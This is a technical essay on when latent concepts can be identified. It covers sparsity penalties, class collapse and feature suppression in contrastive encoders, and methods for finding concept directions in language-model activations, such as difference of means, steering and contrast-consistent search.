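The practical recommendation is to penalise the generator's Jacobian so that each latent affects few observed variables. Zheng and colleagues call this dependency sparsity. They contrast it with latent sparsity, which keeps most latents near zero for any given input and is the principle behind sparse autoencoders.

They first added the penalty to a VAE and trained it on 10,000 simulated examples, with three to five latents. They also ran it with the penalty switched off, a control missing from the 2025 paper. The table gives the MCC for data in which every latent affects every variable ("dense") and for data that satisfy sufficient diversity ("diverse").

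| Latents | Dense data | Diverse data, no penalty | Diverse data, dependency penalty | Diverse data, Hessian Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The penalty improves recovery by 0.10 to 0.15. But about two-thirds of the gap between dense and diverse data appears even without it, probably because latents that affect fewer variables are less mixed to begin with. The 2025 simulations compared two kinds of data similarly, so part of their gap may have the same explanation.

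The scores are also well short of 1. With three latents, a rotation that thoroughly mixes all of them can reach an MCC of 0.67, so the result without a penalty shows little recovery of the latents. Zheng and colleagues write that their penalty outperforms the Hessian Penalty, an older method that discourages latents from interacting and has no identifiability guarantee in this setting. The two methods score almost the same with three and four latents, and differ by 0.03 with five.

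The image experiments added the dependency penalty to three existing methods: FactorVAE (a VAE), EncDiff (a diffusion model) and DisCo (a generative adversarial network). The datasets were Shapes3D, Cars3D and MPI3D, whose true factors are known. Each cell below shows the score without and with the penalty, averaged over three seeds. "Factor" is the FactorVAE score, which measures how reliably one can tell from the coordinates which true factor was held fixed.

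| Method | Shapes3D Factor | Shapes3D DCI | Cars3D Factor | Cars3D DCI | MPI3D Factor | MPI3D DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.833 → 0.871 | 0.484 → 0.575 | 0.708 → 0.752 | 0.135 → 0.144 | 0.599 → 0.639 | 0.345 → 0.384 |
| EncDiff | 0.9999 → 1.0000 | 0.901 → 0.947 | **0.779 → 0.756** | 0.250 → 0.256 | 0.868 → 0.881 | **0.676 → 0.667** |
| DisCo | 0.852 → 0.868 | 0.710 → 0.712 | 0.727 → 0.789 | 0.319 → 0.320 | 0.396 → 0.410 | 0.306 → 0.324 |

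The penalty raised the score in 16 of the 18 cells. The two exceptions, in bold, are EncDiff's FactorVAE score on Cars3D and its DCI score on MPI3D, where latent sparsity did best with 0.684. Most of the gains are small. Only one, for FactorVAE on Cars3D, is larger than the standard deviations of both results, and several are 0.002 or less.

Still, each measure improved in eight of nine comparisons. If the penalty made no difference and the comparisons were independent, this would happen about 2% of the time, so the penalty probably helps a little on these benchmarks. The evidence against latent sparsity is weaker, because some of its averages appear to include failed runs. For instance, FactorVAE with latent sparsity scored 0.501 on Cars3D with a standard deviation of 0.434.

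The benchmark results do not test the theorem itself. The methods might improve because the datasets satisfy the structural condition, or because a smoother, simpler generator is easier to learn. Comparing the learned pattern of connections with the true one would help distinguish these explanations, and this is at least partly possible because the datasets' factors are known.

### What children compare

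The 2025 paper draws its title picture and its motivation from human learning. Zheng and colleagues argue that people learn concepts by contrasting classes, and they cite Gentner and Namy (1999), *Comparison in the Development of Categories*, among others. But the children in that study compared members of the same category. Four-year-olds learned a made-up word for either one picture or several pictures of one kind of thing, such as fruit, and then chose another example of the word from two options. After seeing an apple, for example, they chose between a banana, which is also a fruit, and a balloon, which looks more like the apple. Children who had seen several members of the category chose the option from that category more often than those who had seen only one. In a later account, Gentner and Namy describe the same pattern with vehicles, where children who saw only a bicycle or only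 a tricycle tended to extend the word to eyeglasses rather than to a skateboard.

Gentner and Namy's explanation is that comparison draws attention to what the examples share, especially relations that are not obvious from their appearance. A follow-up, *Making a Silk Purse Out of Two Sow's Ears* (Namy and Gentner, 2002), tested the prediction that comparison helps only when the examples share such relations. The 2025 theorem uses differences between classes instead. In its appendix, Zheng and colleagues write that an infant comparing cats with dogs cannot distinctly learn "furry" or "four-legged", because both animals have these features. Yet their lay summary says children learn "animal" by comparing a cat, a dog and a bird. Gentner and Namy's task is closer to contrastive training with partners from the same class, where the encoder keeps what the partners share.

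Other experiments study contrast between categories. In *Comparison Versus Contrast*, Ankowski, Vlach and Sandhofer (2013) taught three- and four-year-olds new words for shades of colour. Some children saw three objects that the word described, some saw one such object beside two that it did not describe, and others saw a mixture. The better arrangement depended on how much the members of a category had in common and how much the examples varied in irrelevant ways. Ankowski and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which adults learned the names of imaginary sea creatures best when they saw different kinds side by side. People therefore seem to use both similarities within a category and differences between categories. The analogy with the theorem is reasonable but loose, and these experiments provide no evidence that the classes in a dataset satisfy structural diversity.

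## Why a trained contrastive encoder can miss concepts that a theorem says are recoverable

As Zheng and colleagues note, comparison between classes inspired the 2025 structural theorem but is not its estimation method. The theorem needs a model of $p(x \mid c)$, the whole distribution of photographs within each class. A classifier or a contrastive encoder learns less than that. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(x \mid c) = \log p(c \mid x) + \log p(x) - \log p(c).$$

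A classifier learns the first term on the right. The last term depends only on how common the class is. The middle term, which measures how probable the photograph is in the unsorted pile, does not appear in the classifier's loss. Contrastive losses leave it out too, since their ideal scores are log ratios such as $\log p(x \mid c) - \log p(x)$.

An encoder trained on ratios can ignore lighting without increasing its loss if lighting has the same distribution in both folders. It can also ignore a concept that differs between the folders, with almost no increase in loss, if another concept is already enough to tell the folders apart.

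### What a sleek body is worth

Suppose that sharks and turtles are equally common, and reduce each photograph to two yes-or-no facts. Something like a shell is visible in 99.9% of turtle photographs and 0.1% of shark photographs. The body looks sleek in 80% of shark photographs and 20% of turtle photographs. Within each class the two facts are independent. The lowest possible cross-entropy then depends on what the encoder keeps:

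| The encoder keeps | Lowest classification loss |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.6931 |
| sleek body | 0.5004 |
| shell | 0.0079 |
| both | 0.0071 |

Encoding the sleek body alone lowers the loss by 0.193. When the encoder already encodes the shell, adding the sleek body lowers the loss by only 0.0008.

Suppose we instead fit $p(x \mid c)$ with a model that has the right frequencies for the shell but makes sleek bodies equally common in both classes. The two facts are independent within a class, so their log-probabilities add, and the model's average log-likelihood falls short by 0.193 however informative the shell is. Nearly all of this shortfall (0.192) comes from $\log p(x)$, because the model doesn't reproduce the tendency of sleek bodies to go with missing shells in the unsorted pile. The classifier's term accounts for the remaining 0.0008.

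This is probably why time-contrastive learning failed in Khemakhem and colleagues' experiment where a single observed variable was enough to identify the time segment, while their likelihood-based method succeeded.

The theorems avoid the problem through two assumptions. They assume the encoder reaches an exact optimum, where it must reproduce every log ratio perfectly and so cannot miss even a gain of 0.0008. They also typically assume positive densities, so every photograph is possible in every class and the log ratios stay finite.

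Training meets neither assumption. A training set usually contains each photograph once, with one label, so the training loss is lowest when the network gives that label a probability of 1, even if the photograph is ambiguous. And long before that point, the loss becomes almost flat. Lyu and Fu use the curvature of the logistic loss at a score $r$,

$$\frac{e^{r}}{(1+e^{r})^2},$$

in their error analysis. It is 0.25 at $r = 0$ and about 0.001 at $r = 6.9$, the log ratio that the shell provides here. A small error in the score therefore costs about 250 times less once the shell has settled the class.

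### Collapse within classes

In 2020, Papyan and others reported that when training continues after a classifier gets every training example right, the features of each class shrink towards a single point, an effect known as *neural collapse*. Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021) showed in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* that this collapse minimizes both softmax cross-entropy and supervised contrastive loss, which treats members of the same class as partners.

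Their theorem assumes equally common classes, features of bounded length and an encoder flexible enough to place every training example anywhere. The space must also have at least $K-1$ dimensions for $K$ classes. The loss then reaches its minimum only if all examples of a class share one point and the $K$ points form a regular simplex. For two classes this means two opposite points, for three an equilateral triangle, and for four a tetrahedron. If features have length at most $\rho$ and class weight vectors length at most $r$, the cross-entropy cannot fall below

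$$\log\left(1 + (K-1)\,e^{-K\rho r/(K-1)}\right),$$

and only the collapsed arrangement reaches this value.

Cross-entropy leads to this collapse because, once the class weights are fixed, every turtle photograph has the same optimal feature vector, the only one that gives "turtle" the highest probability. A flexible encoder therefore maps all the training photographs of turtles to that vector, which discards shell size, pose and everything else that varies among those photographs.

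Graf and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on standard image datasets and found that both losses led towards this arrangement. Networks trained with the supervised contrastive loss came closer to it and classified new images better. Classification benchmarks therefore do not show when concepts are disappearing, and may even favour encoders that lose more of them. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) later proved the same kind of collapse for a related supervised contrastive loss.

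These results describe the training photographs. An encoder might still distinguish new turtles. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) asked when it does in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* In their model, an example has a class feature (dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or not), one irrelevant feature such as a grass background, and noise. The encoder is linear, and it is trained with a simpler loss related to InfoNCE that squares the dot products of unrelated examples.

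Some encoders provably minimise the loss, and so map every dog in the training set to one point, yet separate new fluffy dogs from other new dogs almost perfectly. They can do this because the data have far more dimensions than there are training examples, which leaves directions that the training loss doesn't constrain. But if the subclass feature, here fluffiness, averages to zero, the loss-minimising encoder with the smallest weights doesn't encode it at all, and no linear readout does better than chance. Both encoders have the same training loss, so whether the concept can be recovered depends on which one the training algorithm finds.

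In practice, training seems to find the encoder that ignores the subclass. Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with only its 20 broad labels, then tested how well a linear readout could recover the 100 finer ones. Accuracy on the finer labels rose for about 200 epochs and then fell to a low level, while accuracy on the broad labels kept rising. Some subclasses had reached about 80% before the decline. An encoder saved at epoch 200 would have had a higher loss but been more useful for finding concepts. They attribute the decline to gradient descent's bias toward simple solutions, but call this a conjecture because they did not prove that gradient descent ends at the minimiser with the smallest weights.

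### Spreading a class out again

The usual remedy is to add a loss that separates individual photographs:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{supervised}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{self-supervised}}.$$

The supervised part of the loss pulls members of a class together, while the other part pulls together only views of the same photograph. *Perfectly Balanced* (2022) cites earlier evidence that mixing the two improves transfer, meaning performance on tasks the encoder was not trained for. In the CIFAR-100 setting of Xue and colleagues, a mixture with 80% weight on the supervised part raised accuracy on the finer labels from 26.1% to 41.4%.

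Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, worked out exactly how much of the second loss is necessary. With $m$ equally common classes, a temperature $\tau$ and very many examples per class, the optimum avoids collapse if and only if

$$\alpha > \frac{m}{m - 1 + e^{\,m/((m-1)\tau)}}.$$

For ten classes the threshold is 0.80 at $\tau = 0.9$ and 0.55 at $\tau = 0.5$. At the common setting of $\tau = 0.1$, it is about 0.00015, so almost any amount of the second loss prevents complete collapse. With $n$ examples per class, $\alpha$ must also exceed $1/n$.

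There is a price, because at the optimum the variance within classes and the variance between them add up to 1. Spreading the turtles out moves them closer to the sharks. Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes, and measured average accuracy on 11 other classification tasks:

| Self-supervised share $\alpha$ | Variance within classes | Average transfer accuracy (%) |
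|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 68.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.021 | 68.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 69.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 68.36 |
| 1 | 0.830 | 63.06 |

A moderate variance gives the best result, but it beats near-total collapse by only about one point. The gap may be small because the variance is measured at the projector's output, while the transfer tasks use the layer before it. That layer can keep information that the projector's output has lost.

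Preventing class collapse lets an encoder tell members of a class apart, but it doesn't ensure that the encoder arranges them by concept. At the theory's optimum, any two members of a class are equally far apart, so two turtles with nearly identical shells are as distant as two with very different shells. If trained encoders do arrange turtles by shell size, the reason must lie outside this theory, for example in the network's tendency to give similar photographs similar features.

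### Easy features crowd out harder ones

Training without class labels can also lose a concept through feature suppression, which happens when an easier feature is enough to match partners. A standard test adds a channel of random bits to each image. Both views of an image carry the same bits, which are unrelated to its content.

Suppose that InfoNCE compares each image's partner with 511 unrelated images, and that each image carries random bits that it shares with its partner. Two bits give four patterns, so about 128 of the unrelated images have the partner's pattern, and the encoder still needs the picture to identify the partner. Fifteen bits give 32,768 patterns. In 98% of cases no unrelated image has the partner's pattern, so an encoder that uses only the bits finds the partner almost every time and gains little from the picture.

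Xue and colleagues describe two earlier explanations of the problem. One is that training gets stuck at poor solutions, and the other is that even perfect minimisers of InfoNCE can differ in which features they learn. Their theorems support the second explanation, again in the linear model. If the encoder has too few outputs for all the features, the minimiser with the smallest weights keeps the features along which the examples vary most. More outputs solve this problem, but they do not help if nearly every image has its own irrelevant feature and the augmentations disturb the class feature more than the irrelevant one.

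Their experiments fit this account. On handwritten digits, more random bits made suppression worse, and a larger representation reduced it, except with 15 bits. With CIFAR-10 images and two random bits, widening a ResNet-18 from 4 to 128 raised accuracy on the finer of two sets of labels from 34.4% to 76.7%. But a wider network would probably classify better even without random bits, so less suppression may explain only part of this gain.

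Class labels help as well, because random bits do not predict the class. On the digits, an equal mix of supervised and self-supervised loss raised accuracy from 61.2% to 79.4%. On CIFAR-100 with one random bit, both kinds of failure can occur together:

| Loss | Finer labels (%) | Broad labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive | 28.1 | 61.1 |
| Self-supervised contrastive | 34.1 | 52.3 |
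| Mixture (80% supervised) | 35.7 | 63.9 |

The mixture is best on both sets of labels, but it barely improves on the self-supervised loss for the finer ones.

Random bits are artificial, but small crops are a standard augmentation, and von Kügelgen and colleagues' encoder learned only the background colour when trained with them. In identifiability theory, random bits and background colour are latents like any other. An encoder that finds them but misses the digit or the animal has recovered some of the concepts, though probably not the ones its users wanted.

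### What the finite-sample bound depends on

Lyu and Fu's error bound applies to the method of true and shuffled pairs, trained on $N$ samples with $n$ latents. With unlimited data, the proof gives linear equations whose only solution is zero, which means the latents are separate. With finite data, the learned score differs from the true log ratio, so the equations' right-hand sides are no longer exactly zero.

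Lyu and Fu first bound the average squared error of the score. They then put the imperfect score into the equations, with finite differences in place of derivatives, and work out how far the solution can move from zero. Let $\gamma_{jl}$ be the vector of mixed second derivatives of the true latents with respect to encoder outputs $j$ and $l$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its estimate satisfies

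$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\gamma_{jl}\rVert^2 \le O\!\left(\frac{n\,C\,(1+e^{\alpha})}{e^{\alpha/2}\,\sigma^2}\,\sqrt{R_N + \nu + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}}\,\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ no longer stands for a mixing weight. The bound depends on:

- $R_N$, the complexity of the network, which shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt N$,
- $\nu$, the extra loss that remains because the network cannot express the ideal score,
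- $C$, a limit on how sharply the error in the score can bend,
- $\alpha$, the largest score that the network can produce, and
- $\sigma$, which is small when the classes barely satisfy the assumption of variability.

Even if $\nu$ is zero, the bound shrinks only as $N^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

The last two quantities set opposing limits on how different the classes should be. The classes must differ enough to keep $\sigma$ away from zero. But if they differ so much that the log ratio reaches 7, the network has to produce scores that large, and the factor $(1+e^\alpha)/e^{\alpha/2}$ rises from 2.3 at $\alpha = 1$ to 33 at $\alpha = 7$. The best classes for recovery would differ in many ways but still overlap.

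The bound has a gap, because $\gamma_{jl}$ does not detect every kind of mixing. Lyu and Fu state that each latent depends on only one output if all these second derivatives are zero. A rotation is a counterexample, since the latent $(y_1 + y_2)/\sqrt2$ depends on two outputs but its mixed second derivative is zero. The gap can probably be repaired, because the same equations also contain products of first derivatives. These products do detect a rotation, and the same argument should bound them.

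Their experiments support the general trade-off between complexity and expressiveness. In a simulation with two views of two latents, recovery began to decline at 128 hidden units per layer with 5,000 samples and at 256 with 10,000, so more data allowed a wider network, as the bound suggests. They also trained encoders on 12,000 samples of brain activity, recorded through 14 channels, and used five learned features to predict whether a person's eyes were open. The error fell as the network grew, then rose beyond 128 units.

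### Nearly equal predictions, different features

An encoder close to the optimum is not necessarily close to the right features. Roeder and colleagues' theorem requires two classifiers to give exactly the same probabilities before it relates their features by a linear map. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that nearly the same probabilities do not guarantee features that are even close to linearly related.

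Two classifiers can separate the same four classes using two features each, even when no linear map turns the first set of features into the second. For example, one classifier places sharks in the north, rays in the east, turtles in the south and seals in the west, and each class weight vector points towards its own class. The other classifier swaps rays and turtles. A linear map keeps opposite points opposite, but sharks and turtles are opposite each other in the first classifier and at right angles in the second.

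If the features have length 1 and the weight vectors have length 10, both classifiers give the correct class a probability of 99.99%. They differ only in which wrong classes they make slightly more probable, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is about 0.0005. Longer weight vectors make the divergence as small as we like without changing the features.

Nielsen and colleagues prove this in general whenever there are more classes than features. They also simulated such pairs and measured the similarity of the features by mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if an invertible linear map relates them:

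| Length of weight vectors | Divergence between predictions | Similarity of features |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

If every training photograph has one label, both classifiers can also have a training loss as close to zero as we like, so we can't use the loss to tell which arrangement, if either, matches the true latents.

The effect seems to occur in real training too, though in a weaker form. Nielsen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with two features on CIFAR-10 several times. In one run, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another between cars and horses. The two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the similarity of their features was only 0.55. The divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, so this pair shows that equally good classifiers can have different features, but not that classifiers with nearly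 identical predictions can.

The divergence misses these differences because it gives little weight to improbable classes. Suppose one model gives "ship" a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in ten thousand. The difference adds only about 0.0001 to the divergence but shifts the log ratio by 4.6, and the linear theorem depends on log ratios. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a different distance, which compares log-probabilities directly and takes the worst case over classes and inputs. They prove that if this distance is at most $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity between the models' $M$ features, after a suitable linear map, is at most $2M\epsilon$.

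The guarantee is weak in practice. A dissimilarity of 1 means no similarity, so with two features the bound is informative only when the distance is below 0.25. For the CIFAR-10 pair, the distance was about 1.55.

In simulations by Nielsen and colleagues with 4 to 18 classes and 20 random seeds per setting, wider networks had smaller distances between runs and more similar features. Lyu and Fu found that very wide networks recover latents less well. Both findings can hold because Nielsen and colleagues compared trained networks with each other, and networks can learn similar features that do not match the true latents.

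### The costs of each approach

There are still good reasons to learn ratios. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, which a contrastive encoder can reduce to 128 without having to reproduce the rest. Its loss requires only dot products, so any network architecture will work, and the method is comparatively easy to apply to large collections. The results are also useful, and even Lee and colleagues' most collapsed encoder averaged 68% on 11 tasks it was not trained for. Someone who wants to sort photographs or compare brain recordings may not need every latent.

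Modelling $p(x \mid c)$ avoids the problem of the sleek body but is more demanding. A normalizing flow must be invertible, which restricts its layers and normally gives it as many latents as the photograph has pixel values. A variational autoencoder can have fewer, but someone has to choose how many, and Lopez and colleagues found that surplus treatment factors picked up information about the shared ones. The sparsity penalties of Zheng and colleagues add to the computation. With 100 latents, the generator's Jacobian alone has over 15 million entries for a single photograph of this size.

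A likelihood model can also miss concepts because it fits detail instead. In the shark-and-turtle example, making sleek bodies equally common in both classes raises the loss by 0.193 per photograph. Reducing the loss by just 0.001 for each of the photograph's 150,528 numbers lowers the total by about 150. A network with limited capacity or training time may therefore lower its loss far more by modelling the texture of water than by finding the difference between a shark's body and a turtle's.

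## Contrasting texts: concepts inside language models

A language model already contains an encoder, so researchers usually search its activations for concepts instead of training a new network. An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a layer computes as the model processes a text. Researchers mostly look for directions in these vectors. Under the conditions given earlier, the final activations of two models with identical next-token probabilities differ only by a linear map, which turns a direction in one model into a direction in the other. The simplest way to find a direction is to compare two sets of texts.

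### A direction from two averages

Suppose that one set of texts expresses a concept and the other does not. The *difference of means* is the average activation $h(x)$ over the first set minus the average over the second:

$$d = \frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{x \in +} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{x \in -} h(x).$$

To steer the model towards the concept, one adds a multiple of $d$ to its activations while it writes.

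For example, let the activation for a film review be $(s, f)$, where $s$ is 1 for a positive review and $-1$ for a negative one, and $f$ is 1 for formal language and $-1$ for informal. If 75% of the positive reviews are formal but only 25% of the negative ones are, the averages are $(1, 0.5)$ and $(-1, -0.5)$. Their difference is $(2, 1)$, which is 27 degrees away from the sentiment axis. Adding it to a negative review's activation makes the sentiment positive but also increases the formality by half the distance between informal and formal.

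A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the tilt but doesn't remove it. The tilt also depends on how strongly the model represents each concept. If formality takes the values $4$ and $-4$, the difference is $(2, 4)$, at 63 degrees, and the "sentiment" direction mostly measures formality. The tilt disappears when both sets have the same share of formal reviews.

Pairing the texts can help isolate a concept. A steering method called Inference-Time Intervention takes true and false answers to the same questions and averages the differences between the model's activations on them. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, explain that this can work because other differences between the answers average out if the pairs are diverse enough. But if true answers tend to be more cautious than false ones, for example, that difference remains in the average.

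Rajendran and colleagues also argue that the average difference is parallel to the vector that reads off the concept. This holds only if the concepts' directions are perpendicular. Suppose the activation is $s(1,0) + f(1,1)$, where $s$ is sentiment and $f$ is a second concept. Adding a multiple of $(1,0)$ changes sentiment alone. But reading sentiment requires subtracting the second coordinate from the first, which is a dot product with $(1,-1)$, a vector 45 degrees from $(1,0)$. With balanced sets, the difference of means finds $(1,0)$, so it is better suited to steering than to measuring.

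### Datasets filtered by concept

Rajendran and colleagues' main theorem replaces the two averages with log ratios of densities. The data are $x = f(z)$, where $f$ is injective and differentiable, and the latents $z$ may have any density $p$. The aim is to recover only a few chosen concepts rather than all of $z$. An *atomic concept* is a vector $a$, and its value in a text is the dot product $a \cdot z$.

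Imagine filtering a large collection for reviews whose sentiment is about $b$. The filter sees the value $a\cdot z$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and keeps the reviews for which the result is $b$. The filtered density is

$$p_b(z) \;\propto\; p(z)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{(a\cdot z - b)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

A dataset may filter on several concepts at once. Let $S_e$ be the set of concepts that dataset $e$ filters on, $b_{ei}$ its target value for concept $i$, and $y_i = a_i \cdot z$. Then

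$$\log\frac{p_e(x)}{p(x)} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i \in S_e}\left(b_{ei}\, y_i - \tfrac12 y_i^2\right) + \text{constant}.$$

The unknown density $p$ and the generator's determinant cancel in the log ratio. Suppose that sentiment and formality are correlated in the whole collection and the filter responds only to sentiment. The filtered sets inherit the correlation, so the difference of means partly reflects formality. But formality does not appear in the log ratio, so an ideal classifier could still isolate sentiment. The classifier loses this advantage if the filter also responds to formality, for instance because the positive reviews come from newspapers and the negative ones from a forum.

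With several concepts, the datasets must be diverse in two ways. One requirement concerns the table that shows which datasets filter on which concepts. For $n$ concepts it must have rank $n$, and some weighted sum of the log ratios must cancel every squared term while keeping every linear one. For two concepts, three filtered datasets are enough: one filtered on sentiment, one on formality, and one on both with different target values. Adding the first two log ratios and subtracting the third gives

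$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big[(b_{11} - b_{31})\, y_1 + (b_{22} - b_{32})\, y_2\Big] + \text{constant}.$$

The other requirement is that for any two concepts, some dataset filters on the first but not the second. This is structural diversity with filters in place of classes, since the datasets that filter on one concept are never a subset of those that filter on another. Nobody has to know in advance which concepts each dataset filters on.

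Each concept is then identifiable up to order, scale and a shift. For $n$ concepts, the theorem requires at least $n+1$ filtered datasets and the unfiltered one, so five concepts require at least seven datasets, even if there are a thousand latents. Adapting the proof of Khemakhem and colleagues would require $2n+1$, or eleven.

The contrastive estimator trains a network to distinguish the examples in each filtered dataset from unfiltered ones, and the last layer has the same form as the log ratio above. In simulations with two to four concepts among three to eight latents, the $R^2$ was between 0.94 and 0.99 and the MCC between 0.86 and 0.98. With three concepts and linear mixing, the $R^2$ was 0.99 but the MCC was only 0.86, so the network had probably found the right subspace but partly mixed the concepts within it. The simulations did not test competing methods.

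Rajendran and colleagues also tried to make LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, more truthful. Their *steering matrix* averages over pairs of answers, weighting each pair by its similarity to the current text. The table shows how far each intervention moved the model's predictions from the original, and the model's multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

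| Intervention | Accuracy (%) | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 0 |
| Random direction | 25.8 | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 26.2 | 0.06 |
| Weights of a trained probe | 27.0 | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 28.8 | 0.27 |
| Steering matrix | 29.5 | 0.41 |

The most accurate interventions also changed the model most, so part of their effect may come from disturbing other concepts. The experiment assumes that truthfulness is a linear direction, so it does not test the theorem.

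### Looking for truth without labels

Comparing true with false answers requires someone to know which are true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed *contrast-consistent search* (CCS) to avoid this requirement. CCS completes each yes-or-no question both ways, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). One of the two texts must be true and the other false.

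The most obvious difference between the two is the last word. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average "yes" activation from every "yes" text and the average "no" activation from every "no" text. It then trains a linear probe that gives each text a probability $p$ of being true, by minimising

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2 .$$

The first term requires the probabilities to add up to 1. The second rules out the lazy answer of 0.5 for both.

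Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of the datasets. CCS reached an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. Its accuracy also varied about half as much between prompts. When they put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS stayed above 82%.

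The loss does not determine which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues evaluated the probe using whichever reading was more accurate on the test set, though they describe how one could in principle choose without labels.

The deeper problem is that the loss has little to do with truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved this with a short construction. Take any yes-or-no property $g$ of the questions, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, and set

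$$p(x^+) = g(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - g(q).$$

The probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. A second theorem proves that, for a symmetric version of the loss, any probe can be converted into one that predicts an arbitrary property and has the same loss.

Many of these probes are not linear functions of the activations, so CCS might still find truth in practice. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with three language models and 50 random seeds per method. In one experiment, they asked the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla about the sentiment of film reviews and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to each prompt. CCS's accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, and for many seeds the probe instead predicted the added word with 100% accuracy. Two simpler methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and clustering, also found the word.

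"Banana" appears in both texts of a pair, so a probe that detects only that word would give both texts the same probability. To satisfy the loss, the probe needs a direction for a combination such as "positive with Banana, or negative with Shed". The activations evidently encode this combination, which is the XOR pattern from the section on classification.

Other experiments used more natural distractions:

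- **A stated opinion.** The prompt included "Alice thinks it is positive" or "negative", at random. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.
- **An implied opinion.** Example answers showed Alice misclassifying texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new company texts, almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answer. PCA and clustering mostly gave the right one.
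- **Wording.** On TruthfulQA, accuracy improved when the prompt asked for a literal reading of the question, although this should not change what the model knows.

Logistic regression with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations contained the correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that unsupervised methods find whatever feature is most prominent. They admit that their probes may not track Alice's beliefs at all, since a direction for "the two sentiment words match" would give the same results. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that subtracting the averages removes the most salient difference between the texts, but the next most salient difference may not be knowledge.

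### What pairs of opposites leave open

CCS relies on knowing that exactly one text in each pair is true. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, worked out what a learner can conclude from this kind of information alone. Their learner has a list of candidate concepts and reads an endless stream of pairs. In each pair, exactly one example belongs to the target concept, but the learner isn't told which. Every member of the concept eventually appears. The learner succeeds if it settles on the right concept at some point and never changes its answer. The paper uses "contrastive" for such pairs and does not study representation learning.

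A concept and its complement have exactly the same valid pairs, so if both are candidates, no learner can separate them. This is the problem CCS has with the sign of its probe. Li and colleagues show that other candidates can be just as hard to separate. With correct pairs, a list of concepts is identifiable exactly when it meets two conditions:

- The learner could succeed from positive examples alone.
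- If neither of two candidates contains the other, they overlap and together cover all possible examples.

Alice's opinion violates the second condition, although neither paper makes this connection. Suppose one candidate concept is "the stated answer is correct" and the other is "the stated answer is Alice's". If Alice is right about a review, one text in the pair belongs to both concepts and the other to neither, and if she is wrong, each text belongs to exactly one. Every pair is therefore valid for both concepts, so no number of pairs can separate truth from Alice's opinion.

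Li and colleagues also describe the ambiguity as a graph, with a line between the two examples of each pair. The labels in each connected part are fixed except for one overall flip. The contrast pairs from 1,000 questions form 1,000 separate parts, so $2^{1000}$ labellings are possible. These labellings are the arbitrary properties in the theorem of Farquhar and colleagues. Pairs that link different questions, such as "either cats are mammals or 22 + 59 is 237, but not both", would reduce the ambiguity. Enough of them would leave only one overall flip, but someone would need to know that such pairs are valid.

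A concept is easy to learn from pairs if it contains every example except one, because that exception appears in every pair and two different pairs reveal it. A learner can succeed even if any finite number of the pairs are wrong. Any two different concepts of this kind cover every example between them, but everyday concepts rarely do. "True" and "polite", for example, both exclude rude falsehoods.

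### Pairs that differ in several unknown ways

One remedy is to use pairs of texts that differ in varying combinations of concepts. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this. An ordinary *sparse autoencoder* rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. A sparse *shift* autoencoder does the same for the difference between two texts' activations, without needing labels for what changed. For example, the texts might be "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", which differ in three concepts but share the shape and the object.

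The theory assumes that activations are a linear function of the concepts, $h = Ac$. There may be far more concepts than dimensions, in which case $A$ cannot be inverted. But concepts that never change within a pair cancel when the pair's activations are subtracted, so only the columns of $A$ for the changing concepts need to be linearly independent. The autoencoder must reconstruct the differences exactly, using on average no more non-zero coordinates than the average number of concepts that change within a pair.

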